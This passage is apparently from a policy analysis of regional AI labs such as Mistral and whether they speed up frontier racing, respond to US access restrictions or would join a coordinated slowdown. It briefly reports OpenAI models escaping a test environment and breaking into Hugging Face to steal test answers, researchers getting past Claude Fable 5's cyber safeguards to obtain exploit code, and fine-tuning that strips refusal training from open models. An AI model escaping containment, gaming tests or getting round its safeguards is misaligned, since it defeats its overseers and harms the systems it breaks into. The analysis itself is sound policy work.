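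### Leftovers, long shots and bargaining power

Mensch answered the supporters of adoption on 20 October, warning that Europe would get "leftovers" and a "big trade balance problem" if it stopped building frontier models, as Constantin reports. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, added that software companies have already shifted some of their spending from engineers to AI models, and that without European models this money goes to the United States. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists, warns that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget, now under negotiation, "will not exist before 2035". If so, Europe would have to decide whether to build before it knows whether Washington will restrict access to frontier models.

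These arguments are economic, but the complaint about leftovers also concerns safety. American companies and cybersecurity authorities got the newest models first partly so that they could fix security flaws before more people had access. Europeans benefit from fixes to software they also use, but this doesn't help when the flaw is in a European hospital's own system, which no American company has checked. Giving European defenders earlier access would address this problem more directly than a European model that is over a year behind.

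Another reply is that a smaller lab might find a better way to build AI. Leicht mentions LawZero and Ami, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and calls their approaches "long shots". He thinks that if a better approach exists, a leading lab with far more computing power will probably find it first. This is a good objection to relying on LawZero for sovereignty, but a weaker one to its safety work, because the field becomes safer if the leading labs adopt a safer method, whoever discovers it. Governments can also fund such work cheaply, since $500 billion would cover more than 2,000 grants the size of the one to LawZero.

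A follower may also help a country bargain. If access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a buyer and the buyer's best alternative is worth 60, the seller can charge at most 40. Improving the alternative to 70 lowers that limit to 30 and makes it easier for the buyer to refuse a model that hasn't passed its safety tests. A domestic follower has this effect only if its model is better than the buyer's other alternatives to the frontier model, including Chinese ones.

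The United States has more to lose from a more capable follower. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leicht said that a follower releasing open models four months behind the frontier would put American defenders "on a clock", because terrorists and hostile states would get each new capability four months later. He said it would also threaten companies worth a trillion dollars. A follower capable enough to give Europe real bargaining power could therefore also provoke Washington and shorten the time defenders have to prepare.

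### Why an unimportant lab can still be dangerous

A lab that falls behind its rivals becomes less important commercially, but the harm its models can do depends mostly on their absolute capabilities. For example, a model that can help someone shut down a power grid is still dangerous when a better one exists.

At its recent pace, Mistral will match GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model of April 2026, around January 2029. If the frontier also keeps up its pace, Mistral will then be about 38 points behind it on the Epoch index, twice as far as in April 2026. Investors might reasonably have given up on Mistral by then, but if it still published its weights, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro.

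## Whether the leading labs speed up because of labs behind them

In the race models, developers watch their rivals and adjust. Real labs may ignore a weaker rival or overreact to it. If regional champions add to racing pressure, the evidence should appear in which labs the leaders name as rivals and how they act when a lab behind them releases something good.

### Whom the leaders say they are racing

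American labs and officials mostly name China as their rival in AI. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. At a Senate hearing that May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the contest between the United States and China. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July and titled "Winning the Race", treats China as the opponent and allied countries as customers for American AI.

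The companies also do business with some of the champions. OpenAI is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with G42. SK Telecom, which the South Korean government chose to lead one of its national teams, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to discussing the Gulf in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He ranked the actors he most feared might use AI to seize power, and put the Chinese Communist Party first. He ranked undemocratic countries with large data centres lower because most of them have no company that builds frontier models.

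Executives' messages to their own staff are harder to find than their public statements but probably more honest. In December 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in an internal memo that leaked. He delayed work on advertising and other products so that employees could improve ChatGPT. He was worried about Google, which had just released Gemini 3.

None of these statements names a European, Canadian, Gulf or Korean lab as a rival. But France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament in June 2026 that when Americans are asked which competitors they fear, they mention China first, then each other, then Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*. He meant this as encouragement, but he gave no source, and ranking last of the three suggests that Europe is not much of a threat.

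A company that wants faster permits or lighter rules from Washington has a reason to talk about China but not Mistral, so its public statements are weak evidence of which competitors worry it. Altman's memo is better evidence, but it is a single case.

### How the leaders reacted to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's release of R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 is the best precedent for a follower worrying the leaders. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward.

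OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, soon after R1 but on the schedule it had already set. It had announced the model in December with a target of late January, and Altman had said three days before R1's release that o3-mini was about two weeks away.

R1 may have had more effect on the price. Amodei estimated that January that the cost of a given level of AI capability was falling about fourfold a year. OpenAI's earlier small reasoning model, o1-mini, cost $12 per million tokens of output when it came out in September 2024. Over the 141 days until o3-mini's release, Amodei's trend would have reduced that to

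$12 ÷ 4^(141/365) ≈ $7.

OpenAI charged $4.40 for o3-mini. Some of the extra price cut could be a response to R1, but OpenAI had promoted o3-mini as a cheap model since December, and one price is weak evidence.

The clearest change after R1 was a small one, in how much of its models' step-by-step reasoning OpenAI showed users. OpenAI had hidden most of it, while R1 displayed its own in full. On 31 January, Altman told users that OpenAI would show much more, with "credit to R1 for updating us", and it did so within a week.

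He also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 probably contributed to this, as did two years of competition from Meta's Llama. Despite the pressure to open up, OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests.

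The effect on American policy is harder to isolate. Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, but they had been working on it for months. The US government stopped sales of one of Nvidia's weaker chips to China in April 2025, then agreed to allow them again in July. The AI Action Plan did encourage American companies to release open models, which had become a strategic concern because of Chinese competition.

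It is even less clear whether R1 made anyone less careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days, and the paper's sources blamed competition in general. That month, OpenAI also revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stricter than the rival's.

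This clause matters for regional champions because a rival's model can trigger it by being dangerous enough, even if the model is behind OpenAI's. A champion well over a year behind could trigger it by publishing an open-weight model with a hazardous capability, provided OpenAI counted the champion as a frontier developer. Of the written provisions, this one most directly allows carelessness at a lagging lab to lead to carelessness at a leading one.

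Regional champions share some of R1's features. Mistral publishes its weights, charges less than the leaders, and appeals to customers who want control. But R1 was about four months behind OpenAI, while Mistral was about 16 months behind the frontier in April 2026.

Being close behind doesn't seem to have been enough to cause alarm either. Mistral's Large 2 was only three and a half months behind when it came out in July 2024, a day after a larger open-weight model from Meta, and it caused far less alarm than R1. R1 was unexpectedly cheap, had a free app that reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and came from China, the country Washington most wanted to beat. A champion in Paris or Toronto would lack that last feature even if it caught up.

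R1 is fairly good evidence that a follower can change how leaders price and present their products, but poor evidence that a follower makes them build the next model sooner.

### What the US government did to Claude Fable 5

The leaders' home government has had a more visible effect on regional champions than the champions have had on the leaders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

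Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic received the export-control directive that led it to switch both models off for everyone. The ban on foreign nationals covered those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

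Anthropic later tried the exploit on a range of weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could produce the same code.

The restriction then ended in stages:

- On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos to its other partners, at home and abroad.
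- On 1 July Fable returned worldwide, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests.

For two weeks, even American customers had no access to the models, although the order singled out foreigners and several French politicians said Washington had reserved the models for Americans. Leicht thinks the government was worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and barely considered its allies. Fortune (2026) suggests that the real target may have been Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". In neither account was Washington trying to hold back a foreign lab.

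Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. Foreign governments therefore had reason to expect more restrictions of some kind.

### Which decisions abroad followed from it

France has made the most explicit link between AI funding and the loss of Fable 5. On 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI, according to Reuters' *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot* (2026). The Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5* records that a member of parliament asked the minister Lescure that day how France would respond to losing the model, and Lescure pointed to this money. The member had compared the situation to de Gaulle's decision to build a nuclear bomb, and Lescure said the parallel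 seemed apt.

But governments seldom put together a €655 million package over a weekend. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* calls the sum a top-up to an existing effort, which had secured about €109 billion in private investment pledges the year before. The money has to cover a chatbot for the whole civil service, a health-insurance assistant, a public data platform, computing capacity, research and business support. The order probably affected how ministers presented the package more than what was in it.

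Elsewhere, most of the major plans came before anyone lost access to Fable. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). A day later, Canada announced that it would buy stakes in promising AI companies to create "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). The Canadian government had already signed a letter of intent in February to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026), so the grant that LawZero received in September was also under way before the loss of access.

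The terms of Mistral's September funding round also probably largely predate the order. On 16 June Nolan reported that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, or about €3 billion at €20 billion at the article's exchange rate. In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so the amount hardly changed and the valuation rose by around 5 per cent. Investors could have revised their terms in the four days between the order and Nolan's report, but two of those days were a weekend, which left them little time.

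The order may still make the biggest difference in South Korea. The government had already nearly tripled its AI budget for 2026, to 9.9 trillion won, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reports that in August the country's new AI policy chief cited the June order when he argued that South Korea must keep the ability to build frontier models. Edaily found growing agreement inside and outside the science ministry that large-scale frontier investment was inevitable, and that the order had helped to show why. The science and budget ministries both said they had decided nothing.

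According to Herald Business, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and Korea's state internet-security agency joined Glasswing on 2 June, but the order shut them out about ten days later, before they had begun to use the model in earnest.

Opinions differed on whether countries needed their own labs. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Fable or Mythos and should secure access through contracts and credible trade threats. The reaction could also weaken support for safety rules. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising Britain's approach for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity.

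There is strong evidence that the restriction increased political demand for sovereign AI, but little evidence that it has led to funding for a new frontier lab so far.

### Restricted-access programmes

Even without another shutdown, many foreign buyers can't get the most capable models for some tasks. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* lists Anthropic's Glasswing, OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme, and GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI life sciences model, all of which were limited to selected users. Its author, who worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, now argues for state-backed labs as a fallback. The taskforce had decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money.

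The argument is that managed access gives Washington finer control than a ban, because Washington can offer a model to one ally's banks, cut another's usage limits, or delay access for a third. According to the essay, the US Treasury secretary told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. Banks that aren't selected have to defend their software with something else. Mistral is an obvious supplier in Europe, and The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* describes a European push centred on Mistral and backed by the banking sector. The article also notes that the head of Upstage, one of the Korean labs, has a business interest in the case for sovereign AI.

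Access restrictions and imitation may also reinforce each other. Anthropic has tightened its checks on research organisations and start-ups, partly to stop other developers from distilling its models. If more champions try to catch up through distillation, the leaders will have more reason to restrict access, and foreign governments will have more reason to fund champions. These steps are plausible, but there is no case yet in which a regional champion clearly caused a leader to tighten its rules.

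*Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that successful state-backed labs would reduce American companies' pricing power and push them to release stronger open models, as R1 did. The new labs would have these effects only if they improved on the best open models already available, most of which are Chinese and ahead of Mistral's.

### Chips, researchers and contracts

A champion could also affect the leaders by competing with them for chips. South Korea plans to secure 260,000 advanced chips, almost 70 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. While supply is short, this would leave fewer chips for American labs. That would slow the leaders a little, unless the fear of shortages made them place larger orders earlier. Labs the size of Mistral or LawZero are unlikely to have a noticeable effect either way.

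Researchers are scarcer than chips, but the champions are badly placed to compete for them. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so a new lab can take good people from much larger ones. Since then, pay at the leading labs has risen enormously, which is why staff take up so much of Leicht's budget. He also expects the best researchers to avoid Mistral and Cohere because many see these companies as failed contenders.

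Government contracts are easier for a champion to win. France plans to host its civil-service chatbot under its own control, and Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier. Suppose that all of the roughly 2.5 million people who work for the French state would otherwise have used ChatGPT at €20 a month. OpenAI would lose

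2.5 million × €20 × 12 = €600 million a year,

or about 3.5 per cent of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that it reported at the end of 2025. Losing one such customer would be annoying rather than alarming. Losing most of Europe's governments and banks might worry investors, but that has not happened.

Some of the money spent on sovereign AI goes to American cloud companies, which Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* lists among the main beneficiaries. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, and Microsoft sells governments systems that run without an outside connection. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A government that rents sovereign computing from either company may therefore be helping to fund the models it wants to depend on less.

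## Whether the champions would join a coordinated slowdown

The leading labs seem to pay little attention to regional champions when they decide how fast to develop AI. In the second half of 2026, the leaders began calling for slower progress. The champions' responses are the most direct evidence so far of what they would do in a coordinated slowdown, although nobody has yet offered them an agreement to sign.

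### What the American labs proposed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the employees wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

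They wanted governments involved because a lab that slowed alone would lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American labs and policymakers had China in mind as the foreign rival, and that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap.

In September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could soon do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

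- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step could require a lab in Paris or Toronto to slow down, but only if it counted as a frontier company.

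At the end of November, Amodei outlined possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using any model significantly more capable than earlier ones to build better models. Amodei again rejected a general pause. But *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that he delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to slow all its competitors in the same way. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company.

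### The European answer

The European response to the September essay was mostly hostile. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026), a Reuters report of 18 September, collected reactions from companies and officials. Mistral accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to consolidate their position through favourable regulation. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy-software company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Lescure, the French finance minister, said he could clearly see the leaders' self-interest in making everyone behind them slow down to keep themselves in first place.

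Others had more specific objections. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image-generating models, feared that "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open development near the frontier. Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, head of the German AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up.

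Kristian Kersting, an AI professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected that under the September plan a few large companies would decide what was dangerous, choose their own inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. This is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme but a weaker one to the November proposals, in which government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and the government could block them.

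On CNBC on 29 September, Mensch called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin reports. CNBC added that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. Mensch did accept part of the leaders' diagnosis, saying that AI agents with many tools could do things nobody expected and that companies needed systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its customers with software that monitors agents, so he was also describing one of its products.

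Mistral said it had no plans to slow down, which is a weaker position than refusing every possible agreement. It was responding to an American competitor's essay, and it might respond differently to a treaty that France had negotiated. But its public statements include no conditions under which it would join, so its refusal is the best guide to what it would do now.

Clément Delangue wrote that it was time "to accelerate", but he endorsed the plan's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. He had good reason to, since OpenAI's models had attacked his company, Hugging Face, in July. The evaluators would also affect Hugging Face little, because its main business is distributing other developers' models. Even so, his answer shows that a developer or minister who rejects a speed limit may still accept inspection, which any speed limit would need.

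### Bengio, Cohere, the Gulf and South Korea

Bengio wanted a slowdown long before Amodei did. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei still thinks that proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In October 2025 Bengio also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

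LawZero has little to lose from a slowdown, which would give its guardrail more time to catch up with the agents it is meant to check. Its support would help a slowdown politically, but it has no frontier model of its own to slow down.

The views of Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, have been closer to Mensch's. He told the Guardian in 2023 that existential risk deserved study but was not a productive subject for public policy. Cohere, the Gulf labs and the Korean teams do not seem to have been prominent in the 2026 dispute, which could reflect indifference as easily as disagreement.

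In South Korea and Abu Dhabi, joining a slowdown would largely be up to the state. A Korean team that slowed down on its own could fall short at the next government evaluation and lose its place in the national programme. Abu Dhabi's labs need American approval for advanced chips, and G42 partners with OpenAI, so they would probably find it harder than Mistral to stay out of a slowdown if Washington backed it.

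Several champions have already pledged to stop under certain conditions. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral, Cohere, G42, TII, Naver and Samsung joined the American leaders in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The pledge doesn't limit the speed of development, and each company chooses its own thresholds. But because Mistral signed it, the company would find it harder to argue that holding back a dangerous model is only an American ploy.

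The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an American set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Amodei writes that it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December, Reuters named six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the accord. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, none of which is a regional champion.

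### Which labs the rules would cover

Lescure's accusation depends on whether the proposals would slow the followers too. In August, before he published the essays, Amodei said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He said many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending (Fortune, 2026).

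California's SB 53, a law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, fits this description. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The rough estimate for Mistral's Large 4 was 1.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the Californian threshold. With the same 3,800 chips and the same efficiency, reaching the threshold would take

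10^26 ÷ (3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 1/3) ≈ 32 million seconds,

or about a year of continuous training.

A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 has a much lower threshold. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that it would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier system and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Mistral could pass that threshold in 37 days with its 3,800 chips. The bill would probably cover Large 4, even though that model trails the leaders by a wide margin. An American law could directly control what Mistral sells in the United States but would have much less power over training in European data centres.

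EU law uses the same number, so Mistral already has to take it into account. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe put much of what Amodei requested into law in August 2025. Those rules require developers to manage risks but don't limit how fast capabilities grow.

Different kinds of threshold would also treat the champions differently. A revenue test would exempt a public lab such as EFAI however capable its models became. A computing threshold would exempt a lab that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power. Anthropic's policy framework, as The Decoder describes it, proposes reviewing the criteria annually and eventually replacing the computing threshold with a capability threshold, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A fixed capability threshold would exempt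 followers only until their models reached it, but one that rose with the best models could exempt them indefinitely.

The waiting period would hardly slow a lab like Mistral, whose new models are usually weaker than ones already on sale. It could help Mistral a little. If Anthropic sold a new model immediately but could not use it in its own research for 90 days, a foreign customer might try to build a competitor with the model. Amodei's wording would prohibit that, but American regulators would have difficulty enforcing the ban in Paris.

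### How much of the gap a pause would close

The table shows how much a follower would gain if the frontier stopped completely and the follower carried on. The follower starts 19.2 points behind, as Mistral was in April 2026, and gains either about 7 points a year, which is Mistral's recent pace, or 14 points a year, which was the frontier's pace before the pause.

| Length of pause | Gain at 7 points a year | Gap left | Gain at 14 points a year | Gap left |
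|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.8 (4% of the gap) | 18.4 | 1.6 (8%) | 17.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 (9%) | 17.5 | 3.5 (18%) | 15.7 |
| One year | 7.0 (36%) | 12.2 | 14.0 (73%) | 5.2 |

A follower at either pace would still be behind after a year's pause, but the leaders would have given up 14 points of progress. At Mistral's recent pace, the gap would shrink to 12 points instead of growing to about 26.

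The actual proposals are milder than a complete stop. Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Three days of progress at 14 points a year is about 0.1 points, or roughly half a per cent of Mistral's gap. In the same model, a mandatory 60- to 90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

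Amodei wants slower progress, not a halt, and this changes the calculation a good deal. If the frontier moves at F points a year and the follower at f, the time the follower needs to close a gap of G points is

G ÷ (f − F).

If the leaders halved their pace to 7 points a year, Mistral would be improving at the same rate and would never catch up. If they slowed to 3.5 points a year, Mistral would close the 19.2-point gap in about five and a half years.

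The calculation assumes that followers keep their pace when the leaders slow down, but they might not. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models, so a pause would eventually leave them with less to copy. They could also speed up, since investors might put more money into a lab that had a chance to catch up. And the leaders could use the pause to buy chips and test new ideas, then jump ahead again when it ended.

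### When a refusal would matter

A pause is much riskier for leaders with a close rival. A lab 1.6 points behind and improving by 14 points a year would catch up in six weeks. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would take about seven months at the same pace. American labs therefore need each other's agreement before even a short pause, and China's before a long one. They could pause for well over a year without Mistral's agreement.

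The champions matter more if a slowdown has to last. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because he doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. If a deal froze the frontier for long enough, Mistral would catch up, and EFAI might have a strong model by then too. Governments could start the slowdown without the champions but would have to bring them in before they caught up.

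Even a lab too weak to overtake the leaders could give them a reason to refuse a slowdown. Customers may leave a lab that stops improving, and a senator may ask why American companies should hold back while a French one raises billions. But so far Mistral doesn't seem to have served as an excuse. The employees who signed the July statement worried about competition, and Lifland's objections to a purely American slowdown are about China.

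China is also a much better excuse than Mistral for not slowing down. But according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Both points apply even more strongly to Mistral, which is further behind and trains on American chips. Washington could allow the sale of those chips only if Mistral joined a slowdown. That might work, but it would also convince many Europeans that Lescure had been right.

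An offer might work better than a threat. After the June shutdown, the leaders could promise European governments reliable access to the best models in return for restraint. They could also share safety methods, much as Stafford and Trager suggest for a laggard that gives up a dangerous line of research. Mensch's government might not object, though he probably still would, since he regards dependence on others as the problem.

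In theory, a slowdown can also survive the champions' refusal to join. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint holds even if a follower never slows down, as long as the follower stays within what people know how to make safe. Mistral's present models may well meet that condition, but a much stronger model might not.

### Self-interest on both sides

The suspicion of Anthropic is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also sees a commercial motive, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call may be sincere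 but thinks the extra time would help the leading labs strategically. Amodei wrote that coordination would let the leading labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which gives Mistral little reason to think a slowdown is meant to let it catch up.

The leaked bill is harder to explain simply as an attempt to protect Anthropic through strict rules. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. A law with a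 low threshold for regulating developers and a high threshold for blocking their models would suit a large company, which can afford the paperwork and would rarely face a ban.

However, Amodei has accepted some real disadvantages. Anthropic let in outside evaluators before any law required it. He also opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas. The six-week delay is weaker evidence of this if it slows progress by only a few days.

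The Europeans have just as much at stake. Mistral had announced its €3 billion round that same month, and its investors are paying for it to catch up. Lescure's government has invested in Mistral through Bpifrance, Proton sells an alternative to American software, and Abbou speaks for German AI companies. Most of them lose nothing by rejecting a slowdown. If the leaders slow down anyway, the followers benefit from the extra safety and have a smaller gap to close.

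These motives don't settle whether slower progress is necessary, but each side could make its position more believable by giving something up. Anthropic could raise the 10^25 threshold in its bill so that any limit on the pace of development clearly applied to the leaders. Mistral could name a level of hazardous capability at which it would join a slowdown, and let outsiders check when its models reached that level.

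## What happens when open release meets hazardous capabilities

A lab that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough. Most regional champions publish at least some of their models, and one agreed to do so as a condition of public support before it had trained anything.

### Which champions have to publish

Most champions release their models openly by choice. Mistral kept its Medium 3 model closed in 2025 and could do the same again. EPFL and ETH Zurich decided for themselves to make Apertus fully open. Ai2 has less freedom, since its $152 million in funding from 2025 is specifically for open models.

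EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, has the clearest obligation to release its model openly. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose it to build an openly available model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Commission had launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one large European model, in February, and applications closed on 13 April (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The model had to have the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters and outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The Commission expected the competition to deliver "open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses. The winner would get up to 2.5 per cent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing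 body, for one year.

Neither announcement includes a safety condition. The Commission specified the model's size, languages and openness, but no test for hazardous capabilities, no level of risk at which release would stop, and no right to withhold the weights. The grant agreement may add a safety condition, and EU law applies to the model regardless. Suppose EUROPA's testers find, a month before the deadline, that the model gives serious help with biological weapons. The consortium could publish it anyway, break its promise of openness, or train a safer model with its remaining computing time. A clause allowing controlled access would give it a better option. Public authorities, scientists and businesses could use the model through accounts, which the consortium could close if someone misused them.

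### What Apertus, OLMo and K2 publish

Apertus, Ai2's OLMo models and some of MBZUAI's K2 models are far more open than Mistral's. The Apertus team published the weights, the training code, versions of the model saved during training, and the means to rebuild the dataset. It also removed text from websites that had opted out of AI training, including those that opted out after their text was collected. Ai2 publishes its datasets for download, along with a tool that finds training data passages matching an OLMo model's answer.

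The K2 name covers models with different degrees of openness. K2 Think was built on an Alibaba model whose training data is secret, so outsiders could examine only what MBZUAI and G42 had added. MBZUAI later trained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch and published its training data as well.

Mistral keeps its training data secret and publishes less documentation. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* reports that this model, the predecessor of Large 4, has no model card, only a link to a company blog post. A model card is the standard document describing how a model works and how it performed in tests.

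Full openness helps safety researchers most when they want to know where a dangerous ability came from. If a model answers a hazardous question correctly, researchers can search the training data to see whether the answer was there or the model worked it out. Developers can then decide whether removing documents would help. The fully open champions are smaller and weaker than the leading models, so the benefits of publishing them have probably outweighed the risks so far. That balance could change with EUROPA, which is supposed to combine full openness with frontier performance.

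### Why publication removes most safeguards

The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, monitors its use for suspicious patterns, and closes accounts. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so users who download the model can leave out the other protections.

They can also remove the refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licences offer little protection, because a developer can rarely find out who has broken the terms.

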